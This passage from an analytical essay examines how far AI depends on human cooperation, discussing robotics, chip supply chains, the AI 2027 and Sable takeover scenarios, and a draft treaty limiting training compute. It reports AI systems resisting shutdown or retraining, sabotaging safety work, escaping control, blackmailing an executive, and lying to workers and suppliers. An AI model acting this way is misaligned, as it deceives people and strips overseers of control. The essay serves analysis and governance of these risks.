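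Tesla is betting that they will. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has started early production of its Optimus robot and installed most of a line that could make a million a year. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, thinks reaching that rate will take "a year, maybe longer". If Tesla reached it by the end of 2028, its output alone would be about two years ahead of the twofold case.

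Lee said rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 2026 figures move in that direction, but a robot's ability to dance at a shopping centre is weak evidence that robots could repair a power station. Lee expects most factories to prefer simpler robots bolted to the floor, with people bringing parts and making repairs. Companies could then automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, which would be profitable but would not make AI self-sufficient.

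### What chip makers know but haven't written down

Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. People pick up this *tacit knowledge* through practice and rarely write it down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

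Cotra has two answers. One is that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable. The other is that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, run the machines badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable automation would be. Most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already, and replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without necessarily making the factory faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC can't expand fast enough for the demand she expects. Collier added that attempts to make chips in the United States have run into a shortage of trained staff. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle to building them is expertise that is hard to pass on.

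The incentive to capture this expertise therefore seems real, but AI companies can't do it alone. TSMC would have to record what its engineers do and let an AI practise on its machines. The company has good reason to keep that knowledge away from competitors, though it could train an AI of its own. Learning by trial and error requires less cooperation but more time. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so ten attempts, each depending on the result of the last, would take two and a half years. The AIs could probably wait that long if their existing chips, robots and power supply kept working.

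Collier also asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain. A company might train an AI on the most valuable steps in chip-making, but it has much less reason to train one to make every valve and chemical that a chip factory buys. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text, and she thinks broad training on physical tasks could have a similar effect. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has an equally large collection of recorded physical work to train on. A new training centre in Cixi, China, with 40 robots, expects to produce just over 90 hours of useful practice a day.

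### People with cameras and earpieces

AI might be able to sustain itself with human workers who follow its instructions long before robots can do everything. Cotra suggested a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which an AI population depends on about a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do at each step. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

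Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more likely. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and the same is true of logging camps, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings.

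Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population. If the number is 20 million, robots would have to take over 99% of the work to reduce it to 200,000, and 99.99% to reduce it to 2,000. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, which would leave between 200,000 and a million people, well below tens of millions. His point about distance closes part of that gap, because a worker who is needed for one hour in a hundred at a remote mine still has to live near it. A figure in the hundreds of thousands seems more likely than either of theirs for the first AI population of this kind, although nobody has mapped the supply chain in enough detail to know.

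AI systems already hire people on a very small scale. Fortune (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, which hired two full-time workers for the physical tasks. The workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, which guarantees their pay. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can find people for single jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 advertisements there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. The work is trivial, but it suggests that an AI with money could get physical help without deceiving or threatening anyone, as long as nobody stopped it from hiring.

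The number of workers AI depends on determines how many people would have to refuse to cooperate. If it depends on millions of workers in many countries, it is vulnerable to strikes, laws and a general loss of goodwill. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough.

### How quickly an automated economy could grow

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) argues that AI and robots could make physical production grow much faster than it ever has. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in the earpiece scenario. In the second, robots build and run factories that make more robots. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products from individual atoms. Davidson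 and MacAskill discuss a case for production eventually doubling every week, and the limits natural resources would set.

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot able to replace human workers would earn back its price in less than six months. Owners who spent all the income on more robots could double their stock in months. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot runs day and night, doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour, and pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. These returns would not last, because millions of robots competing for the same work would push down its price.

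Binder's main estimate avoids this problem by leaving wages out. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore it takes to make aluminium. With robots and chips in place of workers, the economy could make everything it needs, and the tables can be used to calculate how fast it could copy itself at most. Production would double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and because there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff.

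That is the speed once the robots and automated factories exist. If AGI arrived tomorrow, Binder's model suggests that total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Factories might even hire more people in the meantime.

The estimate partly addresses Lee's worry about repairs. Binder finds that growth would barely slow if robots and chips cost ten times as much, and replacing them ten times as often would have a similar effect. But the calculation begins with an AI that can already do all the physical work, which Lee doubts will happen soon.

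Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That holds only if they are willing to move to where the work is and able to learn it. Even so, an industrial explosion doesn't require self-sufficiency, because a 95% automated economy could grow enormously even though it would stop if everyone died.

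People could also decide not to allow an industrial base that runs without them, but Binder expects at least one country to go ahead because the profits and military advantages would be so large. Governments would then need their citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder compares such states to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

### Superintelligence would probably come first

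Later in 2026, Cotra compared AI research with AI production, which includes chips, power and everything else that AI runs on, in a Planned Obsolescence post. The post calls AI *adequate* at an activity once it can make any progress without people, however slowly, and says it reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy in research, and expects it to reach supremacy there before it is adequate in production. In her view, the research would produce AI that learns new skills from far less data, and automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places.

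So self-sufficiency isn't necessary for superintelligence. People could keep supplying a superintelligence with chips and electricity for profit, as they do for today's models. A very capable AI might even take control while people still did the physical work. It would need to be self-sufficient only to survive without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this dependence and finds that an AI population which relies entirely on people to restore it after disasters can't eliminate them without endangering itself. That protects people only as long as the AI understands its position and the dependence lasts. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers how machines could gradually reduce their dependence on Earth by building up an industry in space. With improved robotics, it expects this to take several decades to a century.

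A superintelligence might find a much faster route. Cotra imagines one directing people and robots in a laboratory to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Living things prove that such copying is possible. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. At one doubling every two days, a gram would become more than a million tonnes in 80 days if it never ran out of water, light or nutrients. A reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested growing larger robots by breeding something that multiplies as fast as fruit flies, then merging the mass into bigger bodies, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.

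Lee doesn't rule this out. He thinks a smart enough AI would probably work something out eventually, but that it may require an entirely different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. People have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Duckweed copies itself quickly but can't make a chip or repair a power line, and an organism that could also do those things would need a great deal of testing. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much of that testing a superintelligence could skip. The early experiments would also need a laboratory, and people would have to run them unless robots had already taken over lab work.

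## Two scenarios and the human decisions in them

Two well-known scenarios about superintelligence differ most in who agrees to what happens. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a company and a government that approve nearly every step. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) describes an AI that escapes its owners' control early and has to find help elsewhere.

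### From automated coding to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with three other forecasters and the blogger Scott Alexander. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, to do more and more of the work of building their successors. A Chinese rival called DeepCent is a few months behind.

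| Date in the story | Milestone | Speed-up of research on algorithms | Decision that lets events continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times | OpenBrain keeps the model to itself and uses it for research |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times | The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and only tightens its security, even after China steals Agent-2 |
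| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | The White House tries to win the race and rebuffs Chinese interest in arms control |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | A committee keeps Agent-4 running, then gives Agent-5 more autonomy |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 times | The President turns down a pause that China has offered |

A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can, but faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the thinking that AI research requires.

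In this story, people keep the power to stop the research until well after their work is no longer needed for it. In June, removing every human researcher would slow OpenBrain down by half. By September, the researchers can barely follow what the AIs are doing. But the company's leaders could still switch the models off, and the President could still stop the company.

The acceleration happens even though chips for experiments are very scarce. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about 50 times faster than they would without AI.

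### The vote on Agent-4

That same month, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging some of their work. They want to stop using it and go back to Agent-3. Someone leaks their memo to The New York Times, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The story splits here. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other, two members vote differently and the result is 6–4 to slow down.

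If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 then persuades the committee to give it more authority. *AI 2027* describes the persuasion as fairly easy, because the members already think things are probably fine and want to beat China. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones are producing a million robots a month, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

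If the committee slows down, many more people have to cooperate. Several dozen outside experts join the project and find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to move most of five rival companies' chips to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

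In this ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still builds a superintelligence, but one that obeys the committee. The vote therefore decides whether people stay in control, and which people, but superintelligence arrives either way.

So few people affect the outcome as much because of secrecy as because of speed. Congress, foreign governments and the public all object, but they learn about Agent-4 only in October and have little time to act. If OpenBrain had told outsiders in January what its models could do, they would have had nine more months to respond.

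### How the forecasts have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised this to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% and checked some of the predictions about China.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
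|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How far the best Chinese models are behind, mid-2026 | About six months | About seven months |
| China starts merging its AI research into one national project | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

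The most important prediction, about how much AI speeds up AI research, at first looked badly wrong. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The 65% average mostly reflected other measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Their view changed in November because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive forecast.

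All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, previously gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

This is a large revision to base mainly on one report, especially since METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also used simple extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but several of these rely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Naam compares the scenario's original curve with companies' measurements of their own work and finds that the curve overstates the length of task AI can do by a factor of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. If long research tasks turn out to be the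 bottleneck, the forecasts will probably move back again.

These forecasts have changed a lot before. In 2018, Kokotajlo expected AGI in roughly 2070. By late 2020 he expected it in 2030, and by late 2022 in 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But sceptical forecasts have also been inaccurate lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies mostly expected faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off.

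The new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They estimate how fast AI could advance if people kept making the decisions in the first table, so the actual chance of getting there by the forecast dates must be lower.

### A story in which the owners don't agree

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was studying the dangers of superintelligence long before today's models existed. The middle part of their book is a story about Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just trained. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips and asks it to solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out.

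Sable works out that it could achieve more of what it wants if Galvanic could not retrain it. It secretly gets copies of itself running outside the company's control. It is very capable but not yet a superintelligence, so it needs computing power, money and people who can do physical work. Some people help because it pays them, and many don't know they are working for an AI. Others know and want to help anyway, and it pressures a few more.

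Later, Sable causes an epidemic. People then give AI far more chips because they need treatments, and more robots because so many workers have died. In the end Sable becomes a superintelligence, stops needing people and destroys them.

Sable has its owners' consent for the first part, because Galvanic chose to train a powerful model it didn't understand and to run it on an enormous number of chips. Society later supplies most of the resources voluntarily, but it does so because of a disaster whose cause it doesn't know.

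Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would unfold like this. They compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can be sure you will lose without being able to predict the moves. This is a good argument about a superintelligence, but it is weaker for the early part of the story, because an AI that still needs hired help might not be so far ahead of the people looking for it. The early part matters most here because people could still make a difference then by refusing to help.

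### Four kinds of cooperation

People in both stories help in four different ways, and each could fail for a different reason:

| Kind | Example from *AI 2027* | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Committee members who have heard the evidence vote to continue | They change their minds, or somebody overrules them |
| Bought | Displaced workers build factories for very high pay | The money runs out, or a law forbids the work |
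| Deceived | Agent-5 shows officials evidence that it has arranged | Somebody finds out the truth |
| Coerced | Agent-5 may blackmail a stubborn official | The victim reports it, or somebody protects them |

One person can belong in several rows. The factory workers, for example, take the job for the money but also have a false belief about what the factories are for.

Knowing cooperation is by far the most common kind today. The chips and electricity for every existing model came from people who knew they were supplying an AI company. Some users also become attached to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Those users wanted a familiar product, not an AI takeover, but their complaints show that a model's supporters can put pressure on its owner without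 anyone organising them.

### AI agents with money to spend

Several experiments have tested whether an AI can run a business and pay people. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, which helped set up the experiment, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

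Claude did this badly. It started with about $1,000 and lost roughly a fifth of it. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic's second report, in December 2025, was more encouraging because newer models mostly made a profit, though they were still easy to fool. When the shop had a problem with theft, the AI offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, where journalists used forged documents to convince the AI that its board had ordered it to give everything away.

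Early failures like these are no longer good evidence of what AI can do. In a simulated vending business that Andon Labs ran in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made far more money than earlier models. It did so partly by lying to suppliers about their competitors' prices and by promising a customer a refund it never sent. Luna, the AI agent that runs a real shop in San Francisco, has hired two people.

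AI agents can therefore hire people for simple work and will probably get better at it. But in all these cases a company supplied the money, the bank account and the legal identity. An AI acting without its owners' consent would have to get these some other way.

Strangers may give it money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Fans of a cryptocurrency it promoted then sent it tokens that were soon worth millions. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, still controlled the account, so this is evidence that people will fund an AI for fun, but not that an AI could spend the money freely.

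### How well AI persuades and deceives

The largest experiment on AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

The set-up that combined the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. Giving people a lot of information worked best. About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

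Effects on choices between real candidates can be smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effect on voters who opposed the AI's candidate was about 10 points.

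In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,200 participants take an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus tried to persuade them to choose a right or a wrong answer. Participants chose the answer the persuader wanted about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% of the time with a person. Claude was more persuasive than people both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones.

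None of these studies involved actions with serious consequences. Participants risked nothing by agreeing with a statement and very little by getting a quiz answer wrong. Persuading an engineer to break the law or an official to give up authority would probably be much harder. Effects of this size could still matter in a close decision. If a committee were split 6–4, an AI would need to persuade only two of the six to reverse the majority, and it could start with the two who were least sure.

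A model has also deceived a worker to get his help. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a freelancer that it had a vision impairment, so that he would not suspect he was helping a machine. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, but it came up with the lie itself.

Evidence about coercion comes almost entirely from simulations. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In one test, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the result is hard to dismiss as a model playing along with a story, because in one version Opus 4 blackmailed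 the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

The experiment did not test whether the threat would have worked. Blackmail is risky for the AI because it shows the victim that the AI is dangerous and gives them a strong reason to look for help. Someone doing a paid job has no such reason.

### Whether it is enough to buy help

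If people will do almost anything legal for money, an AI's dependence on them might not protect anyone. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI needs people only for certain tasks, such as physical work or access to equipment.
2. It can get enough money to pay for them.
3. For each task, somebody will do it for pay without knowing what it is for.
4. Nobody who becomes suspicious will stop the project in time.

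The first premise seems right, and it becomes easier to satisfy as robots take over more tasks. The second is plausible too, since an AI that can do skilled remote work could earn money the way freelancers do. Planned Obsolescence points out that an AI that couldn't earn money could still manipulate or coerce some people into providing what it needs, perhaps in secret.

The third premise holds for ordinary work, such as counting pigeons, which anyone can pay a stranger to do. It doesn't hold for a gigawatt of electricity or a new chip factory, because those require a utility, a grid operator, or TSMC and its suppliers, all of which want to know who their customer is. An AI that can manage with existing chips avoids this problem, as Sable does at first, but to expand much further it would have to deal with large organisations.

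Premise 4 is the most doubtful, because a long project involves many people and any of them might notice something. Suppose *n* people help and each has a chance *p* of raising the alarm. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance each, that probability is 37% for 100 helpers and less than 1% for 500.

Dividing the work into smaller pieces makes each helper less likely to become suspicious, because each sees less, but it also requires more helpers. If each of 1,000 helpers has a 0.1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that nobody does is 37%, the same as with 100 helpers at 1%. Secrecy improves only if each helper's chance of raising the alarm falls faster than the number of helpers grows. That is possible, because a person who sees only a routine order may have no reason to be suspicious. But some tasks look strange however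 small they are, and the work leaves records that investigators could combine later.

An alarm isn't enough to stop a project, though. In *AI 2027*, the safety team writes memos, a whistleblower goes to the press, and Congress issues subpoenas, but OpenBrain continues because the people in charge find the evidence inconclusive and fear losing to China. That seems a more likely way for the need for human cooperation to fail as a safeguard than a perfectly kept secret, because it requires only that people with authority prefer to continue.

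The AI's dependence on people therefore offers some protection, which is stronger when the AI needs large organisations than when it needs only individuals. The protection works best if somebody has already decided which warning signs would be enough reason to stop.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to respond much better than in either story. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

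Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. However clever an AI is, it can do little unless people give it access. Organisations can limit what each system may do, keep records of its actions and cut it off when something goes wrong. They expect such supervision to become a large part of many people's jobs. They think companies have good reasons to invest in it, because those that neglect safety tend to suffer for it. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, lost its permit to carry passengers in California after an accident in 2023 and later gave up its robotaxis.

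Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The quiz experiment is mild evidence against this, since Claude beat paid persuaders even when following its advice cost participants money. But those persuaders were ordinary people offered a bonus, and the sums were tiny, so the prediction could still be right about decisions with more at stake.

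Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that people adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, because anyone with a computer can start using it without waiting for their employer to reorganise. Their scenario also depends little on how fast AI spreads through the economy, because OpenBrain uses its models mainly for its own research.

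Both sides seem to be right about different areas. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in a little over a year, far less than 40 years. The drug rentosertib will have taken almost eleven years to reach patients if all goes well. Superintelligence would depend more on areas where change is fast than on those where it is slow, at least until it needed many more chips or robots. This seriously undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable, but not their advice about limiting what AI systems can do.

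Access is harder to limit when the system is very useful. In *AI 2027*, officials rely on Agent-5 so heavily that they would feel disabled without it, and those who use it outcompete rivals who refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that organisations already restrict access to valuable things, such as bank accounts, because they are valuable. But a bank's controls work because its managers understand how people steal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a leading company's controls failed against models that were not superintelligent.

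In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article in Asterisk magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes much more general and autonomous than it was at the time, and that a strong form of AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Neither group wants present systems to control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own, and both want governments to know more about what happens inside AI companies.

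Their main remaining disagreement is about speed, which determines how much time institutions would have. In *AI 2027*, about three months pass between the first evidence against Agent-4 and the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower than in the story, which would extend that period to about 15 months. Fifteen months is long enough for a board to replace a chief executive or for Congress to pass an emergency law, but much too short for the gradual learning that made electricity and cars safer.

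## Proposals to withhold cooperation

With 15 months' warning, people could refuse to help build superintelligence, as well as prepare for it. Researchers, chip makers, companies and governments all supply something needed to build it. But a refusal causes little delay if somebody else can soon supply the same thing, so the most ambitious proposals aim to get everyone to refuse together.

### Who could refuse, and for how long

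When a town votes against a data centre, the company can usually build elsewhere. A strike by AI researchers would be more disruptive because there are few of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. If those few hundred people resigned together, their companies would slow down immediately. But the companies could hire replacements, and a strike would matter less as AI took over more of the research.

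TSMC and ASML are much harder to replace, but the chips they have already helped make would stay useful for years, so refusing to supply new ones would be slow to have its full effect.

A government can stop every company on its territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developers would probably catch up in a couple of years.

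The six-month figure may be a little low. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that followers advance partly by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as they get closer. Suppose a company is six months behind, half its progress initially comes from copying, and the rate of copying falls in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the company needs about eight months to catch up instead of six.

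| Who refuses | What could replace them | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of one AI company | New staff, and increasingly AI | Weeks or months |
| One AI company | Its rivals | Months at most, depending on its lead |
| The United States | Chinese companies | Six months or somewhat more |
| TSMC or ASML | Chips that companies already own | Unclear, since progress may not need many new chips |
| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | Developers in other countries | A couple of years |
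| Nearly every country, with enforcement | Secret projects | Possibly decades |

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of the last kind because they think that making superintelligence safe could take decades.

### What the draft treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. The main restriction is on how much computation developers may use to train a model:

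| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 operations. Companies could still run those models for their customers.

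These limits are very strict by the standards of late 2026. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 900 times as much computation as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 because models trained with that much computation seemed safe in 2025, and because a low limit leaves some margin for better algorithms that get more ability from the same computation.

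Countries would also ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. Applied research, for example on diagnosing diseases, could continue.

If a country broke the rules, the others would usually start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage or attack its data centres, even if the country had never joined. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily find a past treaty that went this far. Neither superpower seems likely to accept it unless its leaders were already very frightened of superintelligence.

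### Finding and monitoring the chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries would start with the largest clusters. The last column below extends the draft's figures to 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | When authorities should have found all larger ones | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
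|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 200 years |

The schedule is optimistic, and it doesn't match the treaty's text, which gives countries only 120 days to find every cluster. But the largest clusters matter most, and they are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts even without cooling, and satellites can detect the heat and the power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses enough electricity to mask a data centre's consumption.

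For smaller clusters, investigators would need sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. Smuggled chips are a particular problem, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures recur across them.

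Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are being used for. Training requires much faster communication between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables would let companies serve customers but not train large models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the calculations a company had declared. If none of this was reliable enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that can securely report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but they are probably two to five years away.

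Another weakness is political: the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. A country that suspects a secret project in another can request an inspection at short notice, but the coalition's Executive Council must agree unanimously, and both countries sit on it. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

### First steps that governments and companies might accept

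Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the treaty today, so they describe six stages. The United States and China first make a joint declaration, start tracking chips and fund research on verification. They then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next they negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance, and then the full treaty takes effect. In the last two stages, countries use the pause to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and then build it.

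Britain's proposed Manchester Compact resembles the early stages. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced it on 30 November 2026 and hopes to get it agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
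- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of these guardrails is a pause or a limit on computing power. But the first would be hard to meet if governments took it seriously. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A government that insisted on such proof would have to stop those systems until someone produced it. The second and third guardrails could give officials earlier warning of what companies have built, a warning that officials in *AI 2027* lacked.

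In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the statement has 1,224 signatures and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

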